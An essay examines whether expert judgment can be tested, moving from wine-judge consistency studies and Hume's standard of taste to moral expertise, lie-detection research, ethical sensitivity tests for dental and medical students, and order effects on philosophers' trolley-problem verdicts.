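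Experts may be no harder to fool. *Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise* discusses another experiment, in which beginners, intermediates and experts described the smell of a white wine, a real rosé, and the same white wine dyed to look like rosé. The two more experienced groups described the dyed white and the real rosé more similarly than the beginners did, with a similarity score of 0.89 compared with 0.59. In a reanalysis of the data, the dye moved the experts' descriptions towards the rosé by 0.32 more than it moved the beginners', but the 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.64, which just includes zero. When the reanalysis used the seven categories of words in the original publication, the difference was 0.40 and the interval excluded zero.

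This result is suggestive, but it depends on how researchers group the words, so it needs repeating. The result would make sense if practice works partly through expectations, since a taster who expects strawberries in a rosé may be quicker to find them in a white wine dyed to look like one.

### The same wine three times

Judges at wine competitions give overall verdicts, and no instrument can measure whether a wine deserves a gold medal. The organizer can still test the judges by pouring the same wine into more than one glass without telling them.

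Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed tests of this kind from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges received a series of 30 wines, including three glasses from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the three glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

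In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson proposed that to count as an expert, a judge should score at least 0.7 on weighted kappa when judging the same wines again. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and usually treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. In each of the two competition studies he considered, fewer than 30% of the judges would have qualified. Hodgson chose the cut-off himself, and more judges would have qualified under a lower one.

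A judge could reply that the three glasses tasted different to him, since tasting thirty wines can tire the palate and a dry wine tastes drier after a sweet one. Even if this excuses the judges, a winemaker's medal could still depend on which wine they tasted before his.

Hodgson's figures don't show that the judges have poor palates, because he did not ask them to detect anything. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which suggests that some parts of the task are easier than others. Perhaps they notice a fault such as cork taint every time, but are more likely to weigh a good wine's merits differently on a second tasting.

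### Scoring judges when nobody knows the answer

Consistency alone can't identify a good judge, because someone who gave every wine a silver medal would be perfectly consistent. Weiss and Shanteau, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), therefore combined consistency with discrimination, the tendency to respond differently to different things. Their index divides a judge's discrimination by his inconsistency, and you can calculate it without knowing the right answers.

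Suppose that three judges taste three wines twice each, without knowing that any wine has come round again, and score them out of 20:

| | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 12 | 14, 16 | 18, 20 |
| Bruno | 11, 15 | 15, 11 | 17, 15 |
| Clara | 18, 20 | 14, 16 | 10, 12 |

Anna's averages for the three wines are 11, 15 and 19, and her overall average is 15. To measure her discrimination, we square the distance of each wine's average from 15 and add the results, which gives 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. We then multiply by 2, because she tasted each wine twice, and divide by 2, one less than the number of wines, so her discrimination is 32. To measure her inconsistency, we take the distance of each score from her own average for that wine. All six distances are 1, so their squares add up to 6. Dividing by 3, for the three repeated tastings, gives 2. Her index is 32 divided by 2, or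 16.

Bruno's averages are 13, 13 and 16. The same steps give him a discrimination of 6 and an inconsistency of 6, so his index is 1. His scores for different wines differ no more than his two scores for the same wine would lead one to expect. A judge who scored at random would also tend to end up somewhere around 1. (The index is the same ratio that statisticians call F in an analysis of variance.)

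Clara has exactly reversed Anna's order, yet her index is also 16, because the index uses only the differences among a judge's own scores. If wine 1 is the one with cork taint, Clara consistently gives her highest scores to a musty wine. Weiss and Shanteau describe discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise, and Clara's scores show why they are not sufficient. In later tests with mental arithmetic and golf putting, which have a right answer or a target, people's rankings on the index agreed only moderately with their rankings for accuracy.

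The index is still useful for ruling people out. If Bruno's scores stayed like this over many wines, a competition would have good reason not to rely on him, whatever the right scores were. The index is less useful for deciding whom to trust. Asking the judges to agree would not solve this problem, since a panel of people like Clara could agree in favour of cork taint.

A judge might get a high index by attending to the wrong thing. If he gave more points to darker wines, his scores would differ between wines but stay much the same when he tasted a wine again. A tester could detect this by serving him the same wine twice, with an odourless dye in one of the glasses.

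## Whether a moral judgment could be checked in the same way

Hume thought that people judge actions much as they judge poems, by reasoning about them first and then feeling approval or blame. If so, a tester might be able to check a moral judge against a hidden answer, as scientists check a wine taster, but it is hard to say what that answer would be.

### Agreeing about prudence and disagreeing about Ulysses

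In *Of the Standard of Taste*, before the wine story, Hume observes that writers of every nation and age praise justice, humanity, prudence and truthfulness. People usually attribute this agreement to reason, and Hume accepts that explanation as far as the agreement is real. But he thinks some of the apparent agreement comes from language alone. "Virtue" is a word of praise, so anyone who speaks the language has to approve of virtue, whatever they take it to include. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both admire prudence, for example. But Homer's prudent Ulysses often lies, sometimes for no advantage, while Ulysses's son, in Fénelon's retelling of his adventures, risks his life rather than lie.

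Asking a man whether cruelty is wrong mostly tests whether he knows the word, so a tester has to ask about particular cases. Hume takes this approach to the Qur'an in a hostile passage, setting aside its precepts and looking at which actions its stories praise. He claims that these include treachery, cruelty and revenge. Whether or not his reading is fair, Hume is judging the book by his own morality, and a Muslim scholar could have judged Hume in the same way by a different one.

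In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume says that some natural beauties please us at first sight, and that if they don't, no argument will help. In the finer arts, people often need much reasoning before they feel the right sentiment, and argument can correct a "false relish". He thinks moral beauty is mostly like beauty in the arts. For example, people naturally praise giving money to beggars because it seems to relieve distress, but if they come to believe it encourages idleness, they regard it as a weakness. Their feeling changes because their belief about the effects of giving has changed, and an investigator could check that belief.

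### Words that describe and judge at once

The philosopher Margaret Watkins proposes that each mark of Hume's good critic has a counterpart in a good judge of morals. She thinks these traits help people use thick ethical terms correctly. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* gives "rude", "cruel", "friendly" and "compassionate" as examples of such terms. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* explains that Bernard Williams, whose account Watkins develops, held that thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "world-guided". Calling a remark cruel gives a reason not to make it, but whether the word applies depends on what the remark was like. Philosophers call "wrong" and "good" thin because they tell us much less about an action.

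Suppose a rich man gives a dinner and announces that he has paid the debts of his former business partner, who is sitting at the table. Most of the guests call this generous. One woman notices that he read out the exact sum and then looked at the partner until the partner thanked him. She calls it cruel. Moral delicacy would be the ability to notice such details and to see whether "cruel" or "tactful" is the right word for the act. Practice and comparison apply to moral judgment fairly easily too, since someone who has often seen people give and receive help can compare this dinner with more cases.

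Hume's requirement that a critic be free from prejudice is harder to apply to moral judgments. He wants critics to make allowances for a work's manners but refuses to make the same allowance for its morals. A man who is confident of his moral standard, he says, "is justly jealous of it" and won't give it up for a moment to please any writer. This advice would protect a critic well against prejudice about unfamiliar customs, such as princesses carrying water, but not against a prejudice he mistook for a moral principle.

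People can use a thick term wrongly in several ways. The woman would be mistaken if the partner had asked for a public announcement to clear his name. The guests who saw only generosity may have missed how the host behaved. Someone who calls a dentist cruel just because drilling hurts has misunderstood the word. We can correct all these mistakes without deciding whether cruelty is bad.

"Corked" is a thick term for wine. A drinker who sends back a bottle as corked makes a detection claim, that it has cork taint, and a fault claim, that the taint spoils it. A laboratory can check the first by measuring the TCA. It is less clear that "cruel" can be separated into two such claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, philosophers have looked to such concepts to help decide whether there is a robust distinction between fact and value. Perhaps nobody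 could see what all cruel acts have in common without seeing why people object to them. If so, a tester would need to share that outlook to write the correct answers.

Even correct use of a thick term doesn't always support the fault claim that comes with it. An investigator in 1850 might have proved that a woman had a lover and that "unchaste" was therefore the right word. Many people today would accept the evidence but refuse to use the word. Williams worried that reflection could destroy moral knowledge by making people abandon the concepts in which they held it. Watkins thinks her account might escape this threat. She claims only a mitigated kind of moral knowledge, since Hume denied that anyone can know moral distinctions in the strict sense.

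### Why it is hard to score a moral expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts when he has no opinions on their subject or doesn't trust the ones he has. For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs about a field, far more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions in it. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

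*A Paradigm for Your Thoughts* lists Goldman's criteria as the rivals' arguments, the consensus among experts, independent evidence of expertise, signs of bias, and track record. Track record comes closest to the key in Hume's story. Few people can follow an astronomer's calculations, but if she predicts an eclipse for Tuesday afternoon, anyone can see whether it happens.

A moral adviser who says that an act was wrong gives people nothing similar to look at. The objection to testing her runs like this:

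1. A novice can recognise an expert by her track record only if he can check her answers without relying on her judgment, or on other judgments of the same kind.
2. The only way to find out whether an act was wrong is to make a moral judgment about it or to accept somebody else's.
3. So a novice cannot recognise a moral expert by her track record.
4. The other kinds of evidence either only rule people out, as signs of bias do, or depend on somebody having recognised good moral judgment already.
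5. So a novice cannot recognise a moral expert at all.

Michael Cholbi has called this kind of difficulty the credentials problem. Moral experts may still exist, just as the kinsmen could have had delicate palates even if nobody had emptied the hogshead.

Sarah McGrath presents a related argument in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). She considers it a formidable puzzle for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out the argument as follows. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious. But deferring to them does seem suspicious, so moral realism is false.

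The suspicion concerns only what McGrath calls pure moral deference. Nobody minds if John asks a friend which charity saves the most lives per dollar, since she is telling him a fact he lacks. It is also not odd if he asks a colleague to suggest a fair grade for a student who has annoyed him all term, because she is less likely to be biased. But suppose he slaps a man at a seminar, and his only defence is that Stephanie, who knew no more about the situation than he did and was no more clear-headed, told him it was permissible. Deferring to her does seem wrong here, although he could have taken her word on a non-moral fact, such as where Tartu is.

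*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion by treating John as someone who defers to an equal. The difficulty of checking moral experts would make that explanation more plausible, because if John can't tell whether Stephanie is a better judge than he is, he has no good reason to let her decide for him. A realist can therefore agree that pure deference looks suspicious and still hold that there are moral facts, and even moral experts.

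### Cases nobody disputes

A tester could begin with cases on which nearly everyone agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* uses Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who could save a toddler from drowning in a shallow pond, though doing so would ruin a new suit. It says people in all cultures agree about what the passer-by should do. McGrath (2019), in *Moral Knowledge*, lists other claims she thinks many people know to be true, including that slavery in the American South before the Civil War was unjust and that it is right to keep one's promises.

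*Moral Lottery* (2011) recommends something similar in answer to the philosopher Sharon Street, who doubts that a realist can explain why our moral beliefs would be reliable. Suppose we met an alien species and wanted to know whether its moral beliefs were reliable. With no other information, we would have no reason to expect them to be. But if we saw that the aliens were sympathetic, altruistic and concerned for the wellbeing of other sentient beings, we could be reasonably confident in their moral beliefs. By the same reasoning, we would distrust the moral beliefs of aliens who hurt one another for fun, even without a theory of morality.

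Testing people on easy moral cases is a good way to rule out bad judges but not to find unusually good ones. Hume said that strong flavours do not test a palate, and similarly, almost anybody would save the toddler, or at least say they would. A swindler knows the expected answers as well as anyone. Two people who disagree about euthanasia might both get full marks, which would give an onlooker no reason to trust one over the other.

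Disputes like that one led McGrath to argue in 2008 that our beliefs about controversial moral issues do not amount to knowledge. She counted a belief as controversial if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that person mistaken than yourself. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replies that she has not adequately supported her key premise and that there is good reason to think it false. Even if he is right, we would need harder cases than the toddler to show which side is mistaken.

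The list of undisputed cases also depends on when someone draws it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, until recently, the dominant view in the United States and Europe was that homosexuality was morally impure. A tester in 1900 could have listed that view as undisputed, and would then have failed some of the people whose judgment now looks best, because the test would have relied on a consensus that can be wrong.

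A more demanding test would hide an undisputed wrong in a complicated story. The tester might write ten pages about the sale of a family firm, in which a brother lets his sister sign away her share without telling her about a much better offer that arrived that morning. Nearly every reader would call this a betrayal once it was pointed out, but the judge would have to find it unaided. To catch false alarms, the tester could write a second version in which the brother does tell her. This would test delicacy properly, but it would still need a principle that everyone accepts, much as Hume's critic needs an avowed rule. It could not help when people disagree about the principle.

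### Scoring what a judge notices

The tester might instead ask only for facts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, David Copp thinks that at least the best of us have a reliable moral sensitivity. Someone who has it tends to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, draw correct moral conclusions from them, and feel moved to act on those conclusions. If thugs are burning a cat alive, she notices the cat's pain and the much less important pleasure the thugs take in it, concludes that they are doing something terrible, and wants to stop them.

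Copp compares this with recognising dollar bills. Most people can do this reliably but can't explain what makes a piece of paper a dollar bill, so he argues that they can be justified in a belief without knowing what makes it true. That seems right, but a bank can find out how often a cashier accepts forged bills, and nobody can find out how often her moral conclusions are wrong.

What a judge notices is much easier to score. A tester could film a conversation in which one person quietly humiliates another, ask the victim afterwards when he felt hurt, and check whether the judge picks out the same moments. This resembles Goldman's advice to test an eyewitness's eyesight. A poor score could count heavily against a judge, because someone who can't tell when people are in distress will often be wrong about what is cruel.

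A high score would mean less, because a torturer also needs to be good at noticing what hurts. The tester has also made a moral judgment by choosing to score pain rather than, say, whether the speakers used the correct titles. Someone from a society that took titles seriously might think the test had left out the worst thing in the conversation.

Still, the factual part may matter a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who disagree about capital punishment or euthanasia often also disagree about religion, human psychology or the effects of a policy, and that these disagreements might explain their moral ones. A judge who was usually right about the facts would deserve the kind of trust John gives his friend about charities. But two people can agree that executions do not deter murder and still disagree about capital punishment, because one of them thinks some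 crimes deserve death whatever the consequences.

### Waiting for opinion to change

Opponents of slavery in the eighteenth century were often in a minority, and nearly everyone now agrees with them. This agreement may seem to vindicate them, as an eclipse vindicates the astronomer who predicted it.

But the astronomer didn't cause the eclipse by predicting it, whereas the abolitionists helped to bring about the opinion that now counts in their favour. A successful campaign for a bad cause might also produce opinion in its own favour. Opinion can also change back, and if opinion were the test, people would then have to say that the abolitionists had stopped being right. Williams thought that the history of science can support our present theories in a way that the history of ethics can't support our present morals. Presumably a historian can explain why scientists gave up the flat earth by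 citing evidence that flat-earthers themselves would have had to accept.

Some moral changes do involve evidence like this. Defenders of slavery often claimed that the people they enslaved were contented, or could not manage their own lives if freed. These were factual claims, and the abolitionists who denied them were right whatever anyone thought later. Someone could credit those abolitionists with good judgment about people without assuming anything about the morality of slavery, but would not yet have tested their belief that it would be wrong to enslave even a contented man.

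Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, describes a smaller and more promising kind of vindication. He imagines a woman of wide experience whom people often consult in difficult conflicts. Looking back, nearly everyone involved thinks the settlements she proposed were fair. Williamson thinks someone could sensibly judge her understanding of moral matters to be better than their own and follow her advice without second-guessing it.

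She has something like a track record. When she gives her advice, nobody knows how the parties will feel about it five years later, and the losers would have a motive to complain, so it would be impressive if even they came to think she was fair. But they might approve because they admire her too much to disagree, or because they all share a prejudice. In a village where nobody thinks daughters should inherit, a settlement that leaves them out could satisfy almost everyone. Her record is good evidence that she can settle quarrels in a way people will accept, but weaker evidence that the settlements are just.

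### Moral truths that people already know

Williamson thinks that people ask too much of moral knowledge. He argues that if there are any moral truths, we know some of them, such as that slavery is wrong. Someone might object that if we had grown up in a society where everyone accepted slavery, we would have accepted it too. Williamson answers that if we had grown up among people who were certain the earth was flat, we would have believed that, yet we know the earth is round. The objector can fairly reply that our astronomers are real experts and theirs are not, but then a realist may say that a society that tolerates slavery is less advanced morally, just as the flat-earth society is less advanced scientifically.

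Williamson also denies that we need a rule to judge a case. We know that it was wrong to poison a man called Alex, and we are surer of that than of any general principle about poisoning, since poisoning Hitler in 1939 would not have been wrong. Williamson compares such judgments to recognising a face or a kind of animal. A morally competent person can see that a kick was wrong, just as she can see that it was deliberate.

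This is a strong reply to anyone who says that moral knowledge is impossible because nobody can check it. People knew many things by sight before opticians invented the eye chart. But the comparison with the shape of the earth helps less with testing. Someone raised among flat-earthers can watch ships disappear hull first over the horizon without already believing that the earth is round, whereas someone raised among slaveholders still has to make a moral judgment after finding out how much the enslaved suffer.

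The same difference appears if we compare morals with colour. *Epistemology, Moral* (2014) describes the view that people distinguish virtue from vice by a moral sense, as they distinguish blue from red by sight. A colour-blind man can use an instrument to measure the light from pieces of cloth and so check which of his friends sees colours best, but a man who lacked a moral sense would have no instrument for checking which of his friends had the best one.

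The objection seems weakest where it treats most people as novices about morals. Goldman's novice has no opinions that he can rely on in the expert's field, but hardly any adult is in that position about morals. Goldman contrasts the novice with scientists who judge each other's authority partly by their own opinions on the subject, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. If we know as many ordinary moral truths as Williamson says, we can do this too. A man might have a friend who has told him several times that he was being unfair to his son. Each time he disagreed, thought about it for a week, and saw that she was right. He would have good reason to listen to her the next time, although he has never checked her against anything except moral judgments.

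McGrath defends a bolder claim in *Moral Knowledge*, that observations of non-moral facts can in principle count for or against even fairly basic moral convictions. She thinks moral testimony is important here. Presumably the idea is that the man can observe his friend saying he was unfair, and that this is evidence he was unfair if the friend is usually right. But this works only once he has reason to think the friend is usually right.

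Direct calibration cannot correct a mistake that the man and his friend share, and it leads people with opposite convictions to choose opposite experts. A slaveholder who calibrated his friends against his own opinions would have trusted other slaveholders. The method is a reasonable way for people to find advisers somewhat better than themselves, but it could not convince doubters the way finding the key convinced the people who had been laughing at the tasters.

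### A letter found after the dinner

Suppose the host who paid his partner's debts dies, and his daughter finds a letter he wrote to his brother a week before the dinner. In it he explains that he will announce the payment in front of everyone so that the partner can never look any of them in the face again. The guest who called him cruel had not seen the letter, and her opinion could not have influenced what he wrote. So the letter supports her judgment as the key supported the kinsmen's. The host did mean to humiliate his partner, and the guests who thought her cynical were wrong about that.

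It doesn't follow that she is a good judge of people, because she may suspect every generous act. To find out, a tester would have to see what she says about hosts who mean well. The letter also doesn't prove that the partner felt humiliated, since he may have been too relieved to notice. A diary or a conversation with him could settle that, because it is also a question of what happened.

The letter does not support the fault claim that humiliating people is wrong. Another guest, who knows that the partner once cheated the host, might read it and say that the partner deserved to be humiliated. The letter also does not settle the overall verdict. The payment may have saved the partner's family from losing their home, and someone who hates how the host made it might still think it better that he paid than not.

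Finding more letters wouldn't help. If the host had added that he knew it was wrong to humiliate people, this would show what he believed, and he could have been mistaken. A hidden document can only report facts about what someone did, felt, intended or thought, and the other guest could accept them all and still say the partner deserved it.

A moral realist can readily accept this result. He can say that it is a further fact that humiliating the partner was wrong, and that we don't know this fact through the letter. Williamson would say that a morally competent guest recognises the wrong once she knows what the host was doing. On this view, she learns from the letter which case she is judging, and a guest who thinks the partner deserved it fails to recognise a wrong that is really there.

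The realist still has to explain why that guest should care. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts much of Williamson's realism but argues that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do, because any kind of "ought" has an alternative, and a person could know what each requires and still ask which to follow. In that case, even if the envelope could have contained the moral truth, a guest might read it and not care, like Levinson's art lover, who admits that the critics have better taste and goes on enjoying what he enjoys.

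A sentimentalist, who holds that moral judgments rest on feeling, reads the result differently and thinks the letter leaves out nothing that another document could supply. In the *Treatise*, Hume asks his readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact that they call vice. They will find passions, motives and thoughts, but "the vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object". They find it only when they turn to their own feeling of disapproval. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the twentieth-century philosopher A. J. Ayer went further. He held that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only "You stole that money" and adds an expression of disapproval, which can't be true or false.

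Hume's version leaves more room for correction than Ayer's might suggest, because a person's approval or disapproval can depend on a mistake. The guests who admired the host did so because they thought he meant well, and most of them would probably feel differently after reading the letter. So a sentimentalist can say that the letter tested their feelings indirectly, by showing that they rested on something false. He has no similar way to correct a guest who knows all the facts and still approves.

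He could try asking many people, as the Sydney researchers did when they wanted to know whether a leathery taste makes wine worse. Hume allows that whatever turns out to please people in wine or poetry can't be a fault. But if most of the guests enjoyed watching the partner squirm, hardly anyone would conclude that it was all right to humiliate him. Hume answers in the *Enquiry* that someone who calls a man vicious, rather than just his enemy, has to leave his private situation and take up a point of view he shares with others. This would exclude the feelings of guests who disliked the partner or wanted to flatter the host. It might not exclude a stranger who had no stake in the matter, read the letter, understood exactly how the partner felt, and was amused. Hume would have to say that the stranger lacks some ordinary human feeling, as a man with a fever lacks a sound palate. A doctor can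 confirm the fever with a thermometer, but the main evidence that something is wrong with the stranger is that he was amused.

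## Tests of moral discernment in people

Researchers can't measure moral judgment directly, but they have found ways to test parts of it. The tests differ mainly in what they use in place of the key that proved the tasters right in Hume's story. In lie-detection experiments, the tester knows who lied. In tests of ethical sensitivity for dentists and doctors, an author writes an ethical problem into a case, and experts decide whether a student has noticed it. Studies of philosophers' consistency use no right answer and test only whether a verdict changes for a bad reason.

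### Spotting a liar

Whether someone acted wrongly often depends on whether he lied. In American courts, jurors decide whether a witness is telling the truth, and are instructed to consider his demeanour on the stand. A tester can measure how well people tell lies from truth by asking some speakers to lie and others to tell the truth, and recording which did which.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments in which people judged whether speakers were lying. The experiments included 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 judges considered one short statement from each of 16 strangers, and usually half the statements were lies. The judges had no equipment or special training and had to decide on the spot. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

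The judges accepted 61.3% of the true statements but caught only 47.6% of the lies. Calling a true statement a lie is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 38.7% and d′ is about 0.23, compared with 1.68 for the better of the two imaginary leather tasters.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. In 19 studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, were compared with people without that experience on the same statements. The experts were very slightly less accurate, by 0.025 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Across 108 studies with 16,537 participants, accuracy had no significant relation to age, sex, education, experience or confidence.

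A few judges in any experiment do much better than 54%, but 16 statements are too few to show that they are unusually skilled. If all 41 judges had a 54% chance of being right about each speaker, about three of them would still get at least 12 of the 16 right. A tester would have to retest those three on new speakers. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo concluded that these judgments depend more on the liar than on the judge. People more often believed liars who seemed credible than honest speakers who did not. This challenges the view that a few people are exceptionally good at spotting lies.

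*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers two explanations for the poor results. People may look for the wrong signs, or liars may give too few usable signs. Judges did tend to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent, but the analysis attributes their mistakes mainly to weak signs. Bond and DePaulo's comparisons suggest that the face is especially unhelpful. Judges who watched speakers without hearing them were right 50.5% of the time, and those who could also hear them were right 54% of the time. Speakers who had a reason to want to be believed, as an innocent defendant does, looked less honest whether or not they were lying.

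Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence against a judge. The tester knows that a speaker lied, as the people in Hume's story knew there was a thong in the cask, but perhaps nothing in the speaker's voice or manner revealed the lie. People outside the laboratory rarely discover a lie by watching the liar. According to research Bond and DePaulo cite, they usually learn of it days or weeks later, from physical evidence or somebody else. A woman who doubts her lodger's story and telephones his employer may be an excellent judge of people, even if she would do no better than chance at judging 16 recordings.

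A high score on a lie-detection test would support trusting the judge only when she says that a speaker is lying. It wouldn't show that she can tell a cruel lie from a kind one, or that she thinks lying is wrong. A swindler, for example, has good reason to become skilled at detecting lies, because he needs to know when other swindlers are deceiving him.

### Ethical problems written into a dental case

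Muriel Bebeau, James Rest and their colleague Yamoor tried to test something closer to Hume's delicacy. In 1985, they published a study of the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, which measures whether dental students notice the ethical issues in a case when nobody has pointed them out. Students hear a conversation between a dentist and a patient, take the dentist's place, and say how they would respond. Raters then score a transcript of each answer for how far the student recognised each issue.

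Suppose a patient comes in with a sore tooth. The dentist sees that a crown another dentist fitted last year was badly made, and the patient mentions that it cost him most of his savings. One student responding to this case talks only about how to replace the crown, and the raters give him no credit for noticing an ethical issue. Another says in passing that the patient "should probably know" and gets partial credit. A third gets full credit for saying that the patient has a right to know why the crown failed and may be entitled to his money back. All three might have said that honesty matters if the tester had asked them directly, but only the third fully applied that principle without a prompt.

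This method depends on the raters, who may disagree about how much credit a passing remark deserves. Several raters had scored the test for 385 dental students, but they did not agree well enough to meet the usual standard, so the researchers had to rescore the work of 120 students chosen at random. Researchers gave a newer dental test to 107 recently qualified dentists, and people's scores on two occasions had a correlation of 0.71. That may be good enough for comparing large groups, but an individual's rank could still change a lot on a retest.

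The dentist's remark about the crown is a planted feature. The tester knows it is in the case because an author put it there, and a student who denies hearing it has missed it. But the author cannot plant its moral importance. For the test, experts in dental ethics decide by consensus whether the dentist ought to tell the patient, and how much this matters compared with fairness to the colleague who fitted the crown. Experts from a profession that valued loyalty between dentists above all else might have written the same conversation and given the most credit to a student who protected the colleague.

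The test combines a detection claim, that the patient doesn't know why his crown failed, with something like a fault claim, that not telling him would be wrong. A low score doesn't show whether the student failed to notice the patient's ignorance or noticed it and thought it unimportant. The tester could find out by asking the student afterwards what the patient knew.

In *Measuring the ethical sensitivity of medical students* (1992), Hébert, Meslin and Dunn describe a similar test they gave at the University of Toronto in 1990. Medical students in all four years read four short cases and listed the ethical issues in each. The researchers sorted the answers under autonomy (the patient's right to decide), beneficence (doing the patient good) and justice. These lists seem easier to score than spoken replies, but students who are asked to list ethical issues know that there are some to find,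 while a doctor on a busy ward gets no such prompt.

The instruction also makes the test easier to pass without discernment. A student who has learnt that examiners like to see autonomy, beneficence and justice could mention all three in every case, like a taster who reports leather in every cask. The tester could detect this only by adding cases in which experts agree that nothing is wrong.

Even a student who does well without such tricks may not judge well. Rest divided moral behaviour into four parts: noticing a moral problem, judging what ought to be done, wanting to do it, and carrying it out. He and his colleagues found only a moderate relation between noticing and judging. In the records of the 385 dental students, correlations among measures of the four parts ranged from −0.08 to 0.34. Even at 0.34, one measure accounts for only about 12% of the variation in another. Unreliable scoring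 would lower the correlations, so they don't prove that the abilities are separate. Still, someone who notices the patient's savings may not know what to do about them.

### The same cases in a different order

Hodgson tested wine judges by serving them the same wine several times. The equivalent in ethics is to change a detail of the questions that should not matter and see whether the answers change.

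Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some of their cases were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Most people think pushing the man is worse than throwing the switch.

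People tended to condemn pushing the man whichever case they saw first. They also tended to condemn throwing the switch if they saw Push first, but often accepted it if they saw Switch first. The order of the cases affected all three groups about equally, including philosophers who had spent years studying ethics.

After judging the cases, participants also said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death to save others than to cause the death as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than throwing the switch, since his body stops the boxcar, whereas the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared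 with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to shift opinion in the same direction, 70% accepted it in one arrangement and 28% in the other. Among those with a doctorate and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

If people choose their principles to fit verdicts they have just given, those principles can't independently support the verdicts. That would weaken Hume's way of silencing a bad critic, which relies on a principle that both sides already accept. An opponent could get a philosopher to endorse or reject the doctrine by choosing which case to show him first.

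But the effect on principles did not reappear in a larger study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% accepted the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. The new study differed from the old one in several ways, including instructing many participants to reflect, so the earlier result was not necessarily a fluke, but it is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

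The order of the cases again affected verdicts. Each person rated Switch and either Push or Drop from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The table gives the percentage of people who rated both cases the same.

| Cases and participants | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, everyone | 24% | 45% |
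| Drop and Switch, everyone | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The order seems to have affected specialists in ethics more than other philosophers, but the study included only about 100 specialists, and the difference could be due to chance.

These figures show that some people must be making mistakes, even if nobody knows the right answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the order at random, so the people who saw Switch first should have been much like those who saw it second. At least 21% of the people who compared Push with Switch would therefore have changed their answer about whether the two cases were equivalent if they had seen them in the other order. If there is a right answer, those people would have got it wrong in one of the orders. Someone who thinks there is no right answer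 would still have to admit that those people had no settled feeling about the cases.

The study doesn't identify those people, because each participant saw the cases in only one order. The wine competition could identify which judges gave the same wine both bronze and gold, but the study's results show only that a group contains some unsteady judges. Most of the philosophers may have been perfectly steady. To find out whether a particular philosopher is steady, a tester would have to question her twice, far enough apart for her to forget her answers.

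### Whether the philosophers really failed

In the 2015 study, 77% of the philosophers said that they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect. The order of the cases affected them as much as it affected the rest, and it also affected those who said that they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. These results weaken the defence that a philosopher who changes her verdict is learning. It is a good defence for someone new to the problem, who might sensibly change her mind if thinking about Push drew her attention to a feature of Switch that she had overlooked, such as the fact that throwing the switch also kills someone who was in no danger.

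The question about the doctrine avoids this difficulty because everyone answers it after seeing all the cases, so both groups have had the same chance to learn from them. This is why it matters that the order did not change philosophers' answers to this question in 2015. There is strong evidence that order changes what philosophers say about each case, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they believe after considering all of them.

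To test whether participants had simply answered too quickly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Extra time did not reduce the effect of wording either. In one case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between a health programme that will certainly save 200 and one that has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. The researchers also described the same options by how many people would die. In this type of case, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about saving people, compared with 79% when it was about people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

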